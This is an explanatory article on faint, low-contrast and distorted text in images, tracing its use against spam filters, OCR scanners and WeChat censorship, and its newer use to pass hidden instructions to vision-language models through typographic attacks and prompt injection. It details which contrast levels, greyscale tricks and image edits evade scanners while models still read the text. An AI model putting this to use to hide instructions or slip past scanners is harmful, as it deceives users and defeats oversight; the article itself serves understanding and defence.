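# Low-contrast and distorted text in images: evading content scanners and instructing multimodal models

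## What low-contrast and distorted text is, and who can read it

Low-contrast and distorted text in images is writing that forms part of a picture but is so faint, small or skewed that only some readers can make it out. Spammers used it in the 2000s to get advertisements past e-mail filters. Since 2023, researchers and attackers have also used it to pass instructions to vision-language models (VLMs), AI systems that take images and text as input and respond with text or actions. The person using the model never sees the instructions.

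If a white image contains one sentence in a slightly greyer white, a person who glances at it sees a blank rectangle and will probably find the sentence only by looking for it. Image content scanners, which automatically check for forbidden or malicious content, often rely on optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from images. Many OCR programs start by classifying pixels as text or background. They can classify near-white letters as background, which leaves the scanner no words to check. A vision-language model (VLM) converts the whole image into numbers without this step. Those numbers can preserve small differences in brightness, so the VLM may be able to repeat the sentence or act on it.

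The security company DeepKeep claims to have exploited this gap. According to IT-Online, a South African technology site, DeepKeep says white text on a white background got past security scanning and stayed fully legible to the model. This is a vendor's account of its own discovery, so it should be treated as a claim until someone else repeats the test. VLMs also read text in images imperfectly. Models did clearly worse on *VoQA* (2026), a benchmark that puts a scene and a question about it into one picture, than when the question was given as ordinary text, as is usual.

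### Contrast, size and shape

Text has low contrast when its colour is close to the colour behind it. The usual yardstick comes from web accessibility. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines the contrast ratio as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. The ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white.

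Relative luminance is brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Getting it from an image file takes a little work, because the file stores red, green and blue as levels from 0 to 255, and these levels are not proportional to light. Divide a level by 255 and call the result c. If c is at most 0.04045, the converted value is c/12.92; otherwise it is ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* then combines the three converted values:

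L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

For a grey, all three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so L is simply the converted level.

Now put text 20 levels away from its background. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, illustrate one of their methods with a step of this size, on a dark grey patch whose levels lie around 37. The same step on white gives a different result:

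| Background level | Text level | L of background | L of text | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (white) | 235 | 1.000 | 0.831 | about 1.2:1 |
| 37 (dark grey) | 57 | 0.019 | 0.041 | about 1.3:1 |

W3C requires at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text, so both examples fail by a wide margin.

The 0.05 in the formula stands for flare, the stray light that reaches the eye from the screen's surroundings. Flare hardly affects the ratio on white but lowers it a great deal on dark grey. Without it, the ratio on dark grey would be about 2.2:1, since the text gives off more than twice as much light as the patch around it. Faint text on a dark background is therefore easier to make out on a good screen in a dim room than in a bright office.

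Text below the 4.5:1 minimum can still be visible. W3C got this figure by multiplying 3:1, the minimum that older display standards set for people with normal vision, by 1.5 to allow for 20/40 eyesight, which is typical at about age 80. The requirement is meant to make reading comfortable, not to detect hidden text. W3C exempts text designed to be invisible or hard to discern for everyone, so a page could meet the standard while containing a concealed sentence. The nominal ratio can also overstate the contrast of thin letters, because software smooths the edges of characters when it draws them and may make a thin stroke much fainter than the specified colour.

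A person's ability to read small text depends on the angle each letter covers at the eye, which they can increase by leaning in or zooming, while a program has only the pixels it receives. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of Reading*, put the smallest size for full-speed reading at about 0.25 degrees, roughly newsprint at 40 centimetres. Below that size people read much more slowly, and they reach the limit of their acuity at about a third of that size. Letters also need enough pixels to be readable. Very small letters need a grid of at least about 4 by 4 samples each, and larger ones can need more than 20 by 20.

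Rotation turns a line of text within the plane of the picture and leaves every letter's shape intact. Perspective distortion is the change that flat text undergoes when someone views it at an angle, or when software warps it to look that way. Letters shrink towards the far end, parallel lines converge, and a rectangular block of text becomes a lopsided four-sided figure. In coordinates, a point (x, y) moves to

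x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

When g and h are zero, the denominator is 1, leaving only shifts, rotations, stretches and slants, which keep parallel lines parallel. When either is nonzero, dividing by the denominator produces perspective distortion. People handle moderate perspective distortion whenever they read a shop sign from across the street.

### Invisible or merely unnoticed

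To study whether people can read text like the near-white sentence, vision scientists use Michelson contrast, which is the difference between the higher and lower luminance divided by their sum. A contrast ratio of r corresponds to a Michelson contrast of (r − 1)/(r + 1) if both luminances include the flare. The near-white sentence has a Michelson contrast of about 9%, the dark grey example about 14%, and text at W3C's 4.5:1 about 64%.

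The threshold for visibility is far lower. Pelli and Bex (2013), in *Measuring contrast sensitivity*, cite an 1860 review in which Gustav Fechner reported a threshold of 1% for a very wide range of targets. Legge and Cheung give a typical threshold of 1% to 2% for recognising letters. By that standard, a sentence 20 levels darker than white is plainly visible to a healthy eye.

How much low contrast slows reading depends on the size of the letters. Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987), in *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision*, asked people with normal vision to read aloud lines of text that drifted across a monitor, and raised the speed until the readers began to make mistakes. With letters one degree wide, a little more than twice the size of newsprint, the two readers whose results the paper plots read close to 300 words a minute at 96% contrast, nearly 200 at 10%,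 and 30 at about 2%. With letters of 0.25 degrees, one reader had lost about three quarters of her speed at 10% contrast, and the other could not read at all.

So the near-white sentence is easy to read in large letters and close to the limit of what people can read in small ones. In the same experiment, for letters of up to one degree, the smallest size that people could recognise varied approximately with the inverse square root of contrast, so halving the size requires somewhat more than four times the contrast. *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* explains this kind of trade-off by the way the eye adds up contrast over an area, which keeps area multiplied by intensity constant for small targets at the threshold.

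These figures come from practised readers in a dark room who knew to expect text, and ordinary conditions are worse. Legge and Cheung point out that screen glare, poor light, cataracts and age all reduce tolerance for low contrast. The eye-movement experiments in *Effects of Aging, Word Frequency, and Text Stimulus Quality on Reading* showed that fainter text impaired reading more in older readers than in young adults. A designer with a good monitor may therefore be able to read text in an image that a 70-year-old using a laptop by a window cannot see.

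Attention matters at least as much. People focused on a task can fail to notice something fully visible that they did not expect, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers, including the best-known medical example, in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

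Hults and colleagues caution that many of these studies had small samples, and that several showed more than one odd object, so anyone who spotted the first had reason to look for others. None of the objects described above was faint text, so applying the result to hidden text is an inference, though it seems a safe one. Someone who opens a picture to check a chart or a product photo has no reason to search its margins for writing, and can miss a line of grey text on white just as trained specialists missed a gorilla.

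A user who has been warned can find unnoticed text by zooming in or tilting the screen, but would need software to raise the contrast of text below the threshold of vision. Research papers tend not to distinguish these two kinds of text. Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, want their text to be nearly invisible to the human eye, and express this as an upper limit on how much the altered image may differ from the original. This limit is easy to calculate, but it measures changes in pixels and doesn't show whether a person would see the text, or whether a busy person would notice it.

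### Who is meant to read it

Whether people need to be able to read the text depends on its purpose. A spammer wants customers to read the advertisement, so the text has to stay legible to people while the filter fails to extract it. Distortion, rotation and clutter suit this purpose because people can read through them, but letters too faint to see do not. Someone who wants to instruct a model behind the user's back needs text that the model can read and the user can't, which favours faint and tiny lettering. If a scanner checks the image first, the text has to evade that too.

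A result about one purpose is therefore weak evidence about the other. Skewed lettering that gets past a spam filter may be too obvious to hide an instruction from users, and a near-white sentence that steers a model would not work as an advertisement because people would be unlikely to notice it.

Text aimed at a model can be used for jailbreaking or prompt injection, two terms that many writers confuse. Simon Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model, which works because the application joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. He argues that an attack isn't prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are combined. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces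 his definitions.

Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. There is a case for that, since in both an attacker manipulates a model through crafted input. Willison's distinction is more useful for images because it depends on who is attacking whom. A user who uploads a picture with a forbidden request in faint letters, hoping the model will comply where it should refuse, is the attacker in a jailbreak. If a stranger leaves the same kind of picture on a web page and the user's assistant opens it, the user is the victim of a prompt injection. Warning the user might help against the prompt injection but would be pointless against the jailbreak.

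Nagaraja and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker writes into the model's prompt, and indirect when the instructions are in outside material, such as a web page, that the model processes later. Neither definition depends on whether the text is visible. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* states that an injected prompt does not have to be visible or readable to humans, as long as the model parses it. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) warn in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* that radiology systems become vulnerable through their images when they do not treat the text in those images as untrusted input.

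### Pixels, text layers and noise

White text on a white page also turns up in PDFs and on websites, where it works differently from hidden text in images, though reports of the two often sound identical. A PDF or web page can hold a text layer, which consists of machine-readable characters stored separately from what appears on the screen. A program that extracts those characters does so regardless of their colour, so it can read text that is invisible to a person because it is exactly the same white as the page, a contrast ratio of 1:1.

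No person or program can recover text from an image if the letters have the same pixel values as their background, a contrast ratio of 1:1. To be readable, what W3C calls an image of text, meaning text rendered into pixels, has to differ at least slightly from its surroundings. A defender can amplify that difference, whereas to read a text layer, a program only has to list the stored characters. A screenshot of a web page discards the text layer and keeps the pixels, so white-on-white text at 1:1 is lost, while text at 1.2:1 survives as a faint image.

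Readable text also differs from optimised pixel noise, which consists of many small changes to an image that an attacker computes to steer a model. These changes spell out no words, so raising the image's contrast does not reveal an instruction, as it would with a near-white sentence. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such changes to make natural-looking pictures that gave a model's answers a chosen slant.

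## Before 2021: distorted text against spam filters and platform scanners

Before vision-language models came into use, people who distorted text to defeat software nearly always wanted other people to read it. The best-known example was the CAPTCHA ("completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart"), a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. For years, visitors usually had to type a few warped, crowded or crossed-out letters. The test worked as long as people could read the letters and OCR software could not.

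Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a method for breaking one of these CAPTCHAs in 2003. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) described CAPTCHAs as a hard challenge for OCR, although some had already been broken. Much of the difficulty lay in segmentation, or working out where one letter ends and the next begins. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2005 that neural networks could recognise single distorted letters at least as well as people, so designers tried to make the letters harder to separate. By 2014 that no longer helped much. A Google team had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it solved the hardest class of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Google then came to rely more on visitors' behaviour than on whether they could read distorted letters.

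Spammers could get people to read distorted text for them instead of waiting for better software. Virus Bulletin's *Spam Bulletin* (2007) reported that some were offering a strip show in return for correctly completed CAPTCHAs.

### Image spam

E-mail filters of the early 2000s relied heavily on the words in a message. Spammers responded by putting the advertisement in an attached picture, which most e-mail programs displayed automatically, and filling the body with unrelated or random text to mislead the filter. Fumera and colleagues found images attached to 4% of the spam in their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, and to 25% between April and August 2006. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam in 2006.

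Fumera and colleagues proposed running OCR on the images and treating the result like any other text in the e-mail. They trained a classifier on the subject lines and bodies of spam and of legitimate messages from the energy company Enron. They tested it on newer messages, with and without the words that a commercial OCR program had extracted from the images. The table gives the share of image spam that the classifier missed with a vocabulary of 20,000 terms, when they tuned it to flag no more than 1% of legitimate mail.

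| Text given to the classifier | Missed, own mailboxes | Missed, public SpamArchive collection |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Subject, body and image text | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Image text only, where there was an image | 19.0% | 22.9% |

OCR errors hardly affected the results. When the researchers manually typed out the text in images from their own mailboxes, the miss rate for image text alone was 19.2%, practically the same as with OCR. This is unsurprising, since they had seen no spammers obscuring image text at the time. None of the legitimate messages had images attached, so the experiment could not show how often the method would reject a harmless newsletter or scanned letter.

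Fumera and colleagues predicted that spammers would start putting text on uneven backgrounds or borrowing methods from CAPTCHAs. In January 2007 they received a spam image that appeared to use CAPTCHA methods. In *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, Roli, Fumera and Pillai noted the irony that spammers were using a defence against robots to get past anti-spam robots. They also repeated a concern, from a newspaper article, that software good enough to read these images would help spammers defeat CAPTCHAs.

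Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much obscuring the text in images helped spammers. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up the scores of many rules and labels a message as spam if the total passes a threshold, 5 by default. Its OCR plug-in added 3 points if it found at least one listed keyword in an image. The researchers took 1,779 real spam e-mails and replaced the images with artificial ones. They obscured the text in ways seen in real spam, at ten strengths, but kept it readable to people.

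The plug-in recognised every image with clean text. With the distortion at full strength, it recognised none of the images with randomly coloured letters and backgrounds, and none of those with thin lines cutting through the letters. It still caught about 66% of the images with letters at uneven heights over coloured shapes. The random colours worked even at low strength, but the lines had little effect until they passed 80% of full strength, when detection fell sharply.

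The filter as a whole held up much better. With its text classifier and internet-based checks switched on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages obscured at full strength, depending on the method. On e-mails with their original images, it caught 80.8% without the OCR plug-in and 86.8% with it. Defeating OCR was easy but often not enough to get past the filter, because the rest of the message could still identify it as spam. Biggio and colleagues thought OCR would be most useful against phishing, where an e-mail has to look as clean as one from a real bank.

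### Where classical OCR loses text

A classical OCR program works in stages, and text lost at one stage is usually unavailable to the next. It begins by reducing each pixel's red, green and blue levels to one shade of grey, commonly with

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Two colours that look quite different to a person can become the same grey when a program converts an image to greyscale, and text in one colour on a background of the other then disappears before the program looks for letters.

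The next step is binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white. The simplest method uses a fixed threshold, often the middle of the scale, so levels below 128 become black and the rest become white. The near-white sentence from the previous section, at level 235 on a background of 255, becomes white on white. The dark grey pair, 37 and 57, becomes black on black. In both cases, the image that the program then analyses has lost the 20-level difference that is still in the file.

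Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979, sets the threshold from the image itself. For each possible threshold T, the program splits the pixels into a darker and a lighter group and calculates

σ²(T) = w₀ w₁ (μ₀ − μ₁)²

Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average levels. The program keeps the threshold that gives the highest value, because it separates the groups best. If an image contains only levels 235 and 255, that threshold falls between them and the faint sentence stays distinct from the background.

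Most images contain more than that. Suppose 10% of the pixels belong to a black headline, 5% belong to faint text at 235, and 85% are white. A threshold between the headline and the faint text gives a value of about 5,800, while one between the faint text and the white gives about 3,980. The program uses the threshold with the higher value, which keeps the headline and turns the faint text white. Some programs avoid this by calculating a separate threshold for each small region, so that a headline in one corner doesn't affect the threshold in another. However, this method can also turn paper texture and compression noise into black specks that resemble parts of letters.

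The program then has to find the lines of text. A common method is to count the black pixels in each row of the image. Rows that cross a line of text have many, and rows in the gaps between lines have few. If the page is tilted, the gaps don't show up in the counts, but the program can try different rotations until they do. This works because all the lines tilt by the same angle.

Perspective distortion tilts them by different angles. The formula in the previous section describes this transformation, which is called a homography. Its coefficients form a 3 × 3 matrix H with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, 1). To see what a homography does to a page, set a and e to 1, give g a small positive value and set the other letters to zero. A horizontal line of text at distance k from the top edge has y = k, so its points move to x′ = x/(gx + 1) and y′ = k/(gx + 1). Eliminating x gives

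y′ = k(1 − gx′)

The line is still straight, but its slope, −gk, depends on its original position on the page. With g = 0.0005, a line 100 pixels from the top tilts by about 3 degrees, and one 800 pixels from the top tilts by about 22 degrees. No single rotation levels both, so the gaps between lines remain unclear in the row count.

A program can undo the distortion exactly by applying the inverse of H. The matrix has eight unknown numbers, which can be determined from four points whose original positions are known, as long as no three of them lie on one line. The corners of a photographed sheet of paper can serve as these points. A warped caption in the middle of a picture may have no visible frame, so the program has to estimate the distortion from the lines of text, which are themselves hard to detect.

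Once the program has the lines, it divides them into characters, usually by collecting touching black pixels into blobs and merging blobs that seem to belong together, such as the dot and stem of an "i". A line through a letter can split it into several blobs, and letters that touch can form one. Finally, the program compares each shape with known characters. If it reads each letter correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will read a seven-letter word correctly only about 70% of the time. A filter that looks for exact keywords will miss the word the other 30% of the time, so FuzzyOCR, another SpamAssassin plug-in, accepted near matches.

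### Treating the clutter as evidence

Better OCR was one possible answer to image spam. In *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) took another approach, building a filter that looks for signs of obscured text instead of reading the message. Spammers can obscure text to keep OCR from reading it, but doing so gives this filter a reason to suspect the image.

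To detect obscured text, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, used two features that reflect the damage obscuring does to an OCR program's input: characters that have broken apart or run together, and specks that interfere with characters after binarisation. The group described its tests, on a collection of its own spam, as preliminary. *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) also studied combining OCR with text classification, and tried image features that could reveal obscuring.

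These features work better on the spam of the time than on faint text. A near-white sentence that disappears in binarisation leaves no broken letters or specks for the filter to measure, so a filter would have to examine the image before binarisation to find it. Broken letters can also have innocent causes, such as a bad scan or a photograph of a shop sign. This is a reason to treat obscured text as one piece of evidence among several, as SpamAssassin did with its keyword score.

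Spammers also varied the image from one message to the next. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) describes random changes as a way to evade filters that recognise known images by a digital signature. Wang and colleagues responded to this variation by looking for near-duplicates, which requires no OCR but does require an earlier copy for comparison.

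### Reading images at platform scale

By the late 2010s, the largest platforms were running OCR on more images than any e-mail filter had faced. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes a system Facebook built to process hundreds of millions of images a day as users uploaded them. The paper presents the system mainly as a tool for understanding images and for applications such as search and recommendation, but the extracted text could also feed a content filter.

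Rosetta replaced the hand-built stages of classical OCR with two neural networks. When a user uploads a picture, a server resizes it and normalises the pixel values. One network then marks rectangular regions that probably contain words. The other takes each region, scaled to a height of 32 pixels, and estimates the most likely character at each position along its width. A wide letter can cover several positions, so the output contains repeats as well as blanks. For the word LEARNING, the output might be "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where the hyphens are blanks. The program recovers the word by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting the blanks. Rosetta stores the text and its position in the image in a database that other applications can query.

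This method handles words of any length. An earlier design the team tested had a maximum word length and could not correctly read long strings such as web addresses, a serious weakness in a filter for advertising. The team trained both networks first on artificial images and then on real ones labelled by people, so that the networks could handle the fonts and backgrounds of ordinary photographs.

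Rosetta's description includes no step that forces every pixel to black or white, so it appears to avoid the most obvious weakness of classical OCR. Its design suggests it can still miss text for other reasons. The recognition network never receives a word that the detection network doesn't mark. A word seen at a steep angle fits badly into a rectangle, and the detector may not identify lettering much fainter than the training examples as text.

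Neural OCR also introduced a new weakness. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made minor changes to images of printed text that kept the meaning intact for a human reader but caused the OCR software to output different words, including antonyms of the originals. When they passed this output to other programs, a system that analyzed the meaning of text gave confident wrong answers, and a document classifier assigned the category the attacker had chosen. Altered images could also corrupt a sentiment classifier's training data.

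In this attack the scanner extracts the wrong text, and the output may show no sign of the error. An empty result from a picture full of writing might arouse suspicion. Changes large enough to survive being printed and photographed were generally so heavy that Tesseract, the open-source OCR program, rejected the images as too noisy. An attacker who uploads a file directly avoids this problem.

### WeChat, tested from the outside

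Unlike Facebook, Tencent, which owns the Chinese app WeChat, did not publish how it censored images, so Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked it out by experiment. For *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018), the researchers posted images to Moments, WeChat's social feed, from an international account, then checked whether an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number could see them after 60 seconds. Automatic filtering usually took 5 to 30 seconds. The person who posted a censored image got no notice and could still see it in their own feed.

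In *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata found two filters. One used OCR to look for sensitive text, and the other compared the picture with a blacklist of images. They note that the OCR filter worked similarly to many common OCR programs.

To learn how the filter handled colour, the researchers made images with coloured text on a grey background. A person could easily read the text, but it would disappear if the filter converted the image to grey with a particular formula. They tried three formulas and six text colours. Only the images made for the luminosity formula, the one given above for OCR, evaded the filter in every colour. In a larger test with that formula, all 150 images got through, whether they contained one blocked keyword combination or 25.

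The filter missed text that had very little contrast in its greyscale copy but differed clearly in colour to a person. W3C's contrast ratio doesn't capture this difference well either. Pure green text on its matching grey has a ratio of about 2.2:1, below the minimum for comfortable reading, but the difference in hue makes it stand out. The method also depended on closely matching the scanner's greyscale formula. When Citizen Lab tried it on a browser version of Tesseract, a slight mismatch between formulas, mostly in the weight given to blue, made some of the text detectable again.

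Knockel's *An analysis of image filtering on WeChat Moments* also reports that images exploiting the way the OCR filter merged blobs into characters evaded it 96% of the time. Mirroring an image evaded the blacklist filter every time, stretching it worked 97% of the time, and adding a border worked 80% of the time. These rates describe one platform in 2018, and Tencent could have changed its filters after publication.

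To censor private chats, a platform has to block a message before it arrives. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) examines how WeChat did this in real time. WeChat kept an index of MD5 hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the contents of image files. Looking up a fingerprint is much faster than running OCR, but changing even one pixel normally changes the fingerprint. According to the University of Toronto's *Citizen Lab research outlines how WeChat uses high-tech algorithms to censor images*, WeChat therefore analysed images it had not blocked immediately and used the results to extend its blacklist. A new image could get through the first time and be blocked when someone sent it again. Fumera and colleagues had proposed something similar for e-mail in 2006, storing the extracted text with an image's signature so that the filter would not have to run OCR on every copy.

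### Evasion by criminals

Researchers made most of the evasive images in these studies, but in *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues studied images that criminals were using to advertise pornography online. Class Central's summary of the conference talk gives the number of images as over 4,000. In one case, the advertisement led through a link shortener and a redirect on well-known Chinese sites to the seller's page.

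Unlike the subtle alterations of Song and Shmatikov, the pictures shown by Yuan and colleagues have plainly visible noise, altered colours, unusual shapes and transparent boxes alongside the promotional message. The advertisers could accept visible damage as long as customers still found the picture attractive and could read how to respond. The study is good evidence that people evaded platform scanners for money, but those scanners looked for explicit content, so it does not show how often hidden lettering defeated OCR.

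### From separate stages to whole images

Neural networks now do most of the work that classical OCR did with hand-written rules. Tesseract gained a neural recogniser in 2018 but still uses binarisation to find text on the page, which can erase faint lettering before it reaches the recogniser. VLMs don't need a separate text-finding step, and some newer scanners use a VLM instead of OCR. Older filters remain in use because they are fast and cost little to run, so an image may pass through only an older filter before it reaches a VLM.

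## 2021 to 2023: models that read text anywhere in an image

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a pair of neural networks that match pictures with descriptions. CLIP learned to read from captioned pictures, without separate training in reading or a stage that looks for lines or letters. According to the credits in Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it could read.

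One of CLIP's networks turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images from the internet with their N captions and scores all N² possible pairings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector t:

s = v · t / (|v| |t|)

Training raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers the scores of the others. To classify a photograph, a user writes a list of possible labels and picks the one that scores highest. The ability to read probably helps in training because captions often repeat words in the picture, such as the name on a packet or a shop sign.

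### Labels that overrode objects

Goh and colleagues suspected that this ability made CLIP easy to mislead. When they stuck wrong labels on everyday objects, CLIP often classified each object as whatever its label named. They called this a typographic attack. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work for general readers, points out that the attack takes only pen and paper.

The team wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. For one photograph of a Chihuahua, the classifier's top answer was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photograph, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The table shows how often a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors switched to the target class, excluding images it had already assigned to that class. The words altered about 7%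 to 8% of the pixels.

| Word on the image | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. Two of the words in the table do not name their target. The researchers also found a unit in CLIP that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to dollar signs, which suggests that the text affected the result through its associations as well as its spelling.

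*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes units in CLIP that respond to particular strings of letters, such as "-ing", even when the text is rotated or resized. Classical OCR had to level the lines before reading them. CLIP recognised Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, but the researchers found no case in which it connected words in a non-Latin script with their meaning.

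Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, likewise found that contradictory text and pictures led CLIP to absurd classifications. Part of the problem was the choice of labels. If the list offers "apple" and "iPod" but not "apple with a note stuck to it", no label describes the picture properly. Other users soon found that better-worded labels greatly reduced the errors, so CLIP was still detecting the apple to some degree.

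To study typographic attacks, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built SCAM, a benchmark that compares photographs of real written labels with copies that have the writing removed and copies that have text added digitally. This separates the effect of the writing from that of the object and background. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) traces the effect to particular components of the image network and suppresses them without retraining. This improved robustness by up to 19.6% on a version of 100 ImageNet classes with added text, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. The resulting "dyslexic" models suit tasks in which text is a distraction, but not tasks that require reading it, such as summarising invoices.

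These experiments showed that a general image model could read text wherever it appeared in a picture, and that the text could outweigh everything else in the picture. All the labels were easy for people to see, so the experiments did not test faint text.

### How an image reaches the language model

Unlike CLIP, which can only choose among labels that someone supplies, a VLM writes its own answer. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), a paper on jailbreaks, divides a typical VLM into three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, uses a version of CLIP's image network as its encoder, so its developers did not have to train it from scratch to process images or read text.

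The program first resizes the image to fit the encoder's input, which for LLaVA-1.5 is 336 by 336 pixels. Small text often disappears at this step. A screenshot 1,344 pixels wide shrinks to a quarter of its width, so a letter 20 pixels high becomes 5 pixels high, close to the minimum for legibility. Shrinking also lowers the contrast of thin strokes. If a stroke one pixel wide is 20 levels darker than the white around it, averaging it with three white pixels leaves a difference of 5 levels.

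Many later VLMs avoid much of this loss by cutting a large image into tiles and encoding each at full size, usually along with a small overview of the whole picture. A screenshot of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels makes 16 tiles, and the letter keeps its 20 pixels. Tiling requires far more computation, and a tile boundary can cut a word in two. Other VLMs use encoders that accept images of varying sizes. Because VLMs prepare images differently, some can read a faint caption that others cannot.

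The next step, normalisation, puts the pixel values on a scale that suits the network. A common choice is to divide each level by 127.5 and subtract 1, which turns 0 to 255 into −1 to 1. Here are the two examples from the first section, next to what a fixed black-and-white threshold does to them:

| Background and text levels | After a threshold at 128 | After scaling to −1 to 1 | Difference after scaling |
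|---|---|---|---|
| 255 and 235 | white and white | 1.00 and 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 37 and 57 | black and black | −0.71 and −0.55 | 0.16 |

The 20-level difference survives because no step converts each pixel to pure black or white. CLIP's own scaling divides by the typical spread of each colour in its training images, which makes the difference about 0.29. The choice of scale matters little because the network learns to work with whichever one its developers use.

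The encoder then cuts the image into square patches. LLaVA-1.5's patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 336 by 336 contains 24 × 24 = 576 of them. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers, which the encoder arranges in a list x and converts into a vector:

e = Ex + p

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and p records the position of the patch. Let m be a list with a one for each pixel that a letter covers and a zero for every other pixel. If the letter is darker than the background by δ, the vector changes by −δEm. For black letters on white, δ is 2, and for the near-white letters it is 0.16. A faint letter therefore moves the vector in the same direction as a black letter of the same shape, but only about 8% as far.

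The layers that follow update each vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights calculated from the image itself. This lets the network combine parts of a word that lie in different patches, even when the word slopes, without finding level rows first. Depending on their training, these layers can amplify a small difference or obscure it with the rest of the picture. The arithmetic explains why faint text can reach a VLM, but only experiments can establish how faint the text can be.

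Finally, the connector converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The connector is a small neural network in LLaVA-1.5 and a single layer in MiniGPT4, another early open VLM. The language model receives the converted image vectors in one sequence with the user's words and writes its answer one piece at a time. The program never has to transcribe the text in the picture, so a filter may have no extracted words to check.

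### Learning to read damaged text

A network that receives a faint letter still needs a reason to use it. Training supplies one by showing the model images together with the text it should produce, and adjusting the weights to make that text more probable:

loss = −Σ log P(next piece of text | earlier text, image)

When a training answer contains a word from a faded receipt, the model can reduce its loss by making better use of the faded strokes. Photographs contain signs seen from the side, in shadow or behind reflections. Scans add yellowed paper, weak ink and writing that shows through from the back of the page. Screenshots contain a lot of small lettering, including pale grey hints in empty boxes and greyed-out buttons. Developers can also generate millions of documents whose text they already know, then blur or fade them. From these examples the model learns to read bad originals, not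 to find secret messages, but text that someone has made hard to read on purpose often looks much the same.

The language model also brings expectations about which words are likely. An idealised way to write this is

P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context)

Suppose a smudged notice about opening hours contains a word that could be "nine" or "none". The pixels favour "none" by 3 to 1, but the rest of the sentence favours "nine" by 100 to 1, so together they favour "nine" by about 33 to 1. A VLM learns to combine the two kinds of evidence in a similar way, though it does not calculate them separately. Filters that searched OCR output for exact keywords did not use context to correct misread words.

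These expectations help most with ordinary sentences and little with serial numbers, where any character can follow any other. An instruction in ordinary English is therefore easier to recover from poor lettering than a random code. The expectations can also lead a model to replace what is on the page with something more plausible.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gives examples of reading errors. GPT-4V sometimes combined two neighbouring terms in a diagram into one that did not exist, and it could miss characters or mathematical symbols. A blind tester of an app built on GPT-4V complained that it had very confidently named an item that was not on a menu.

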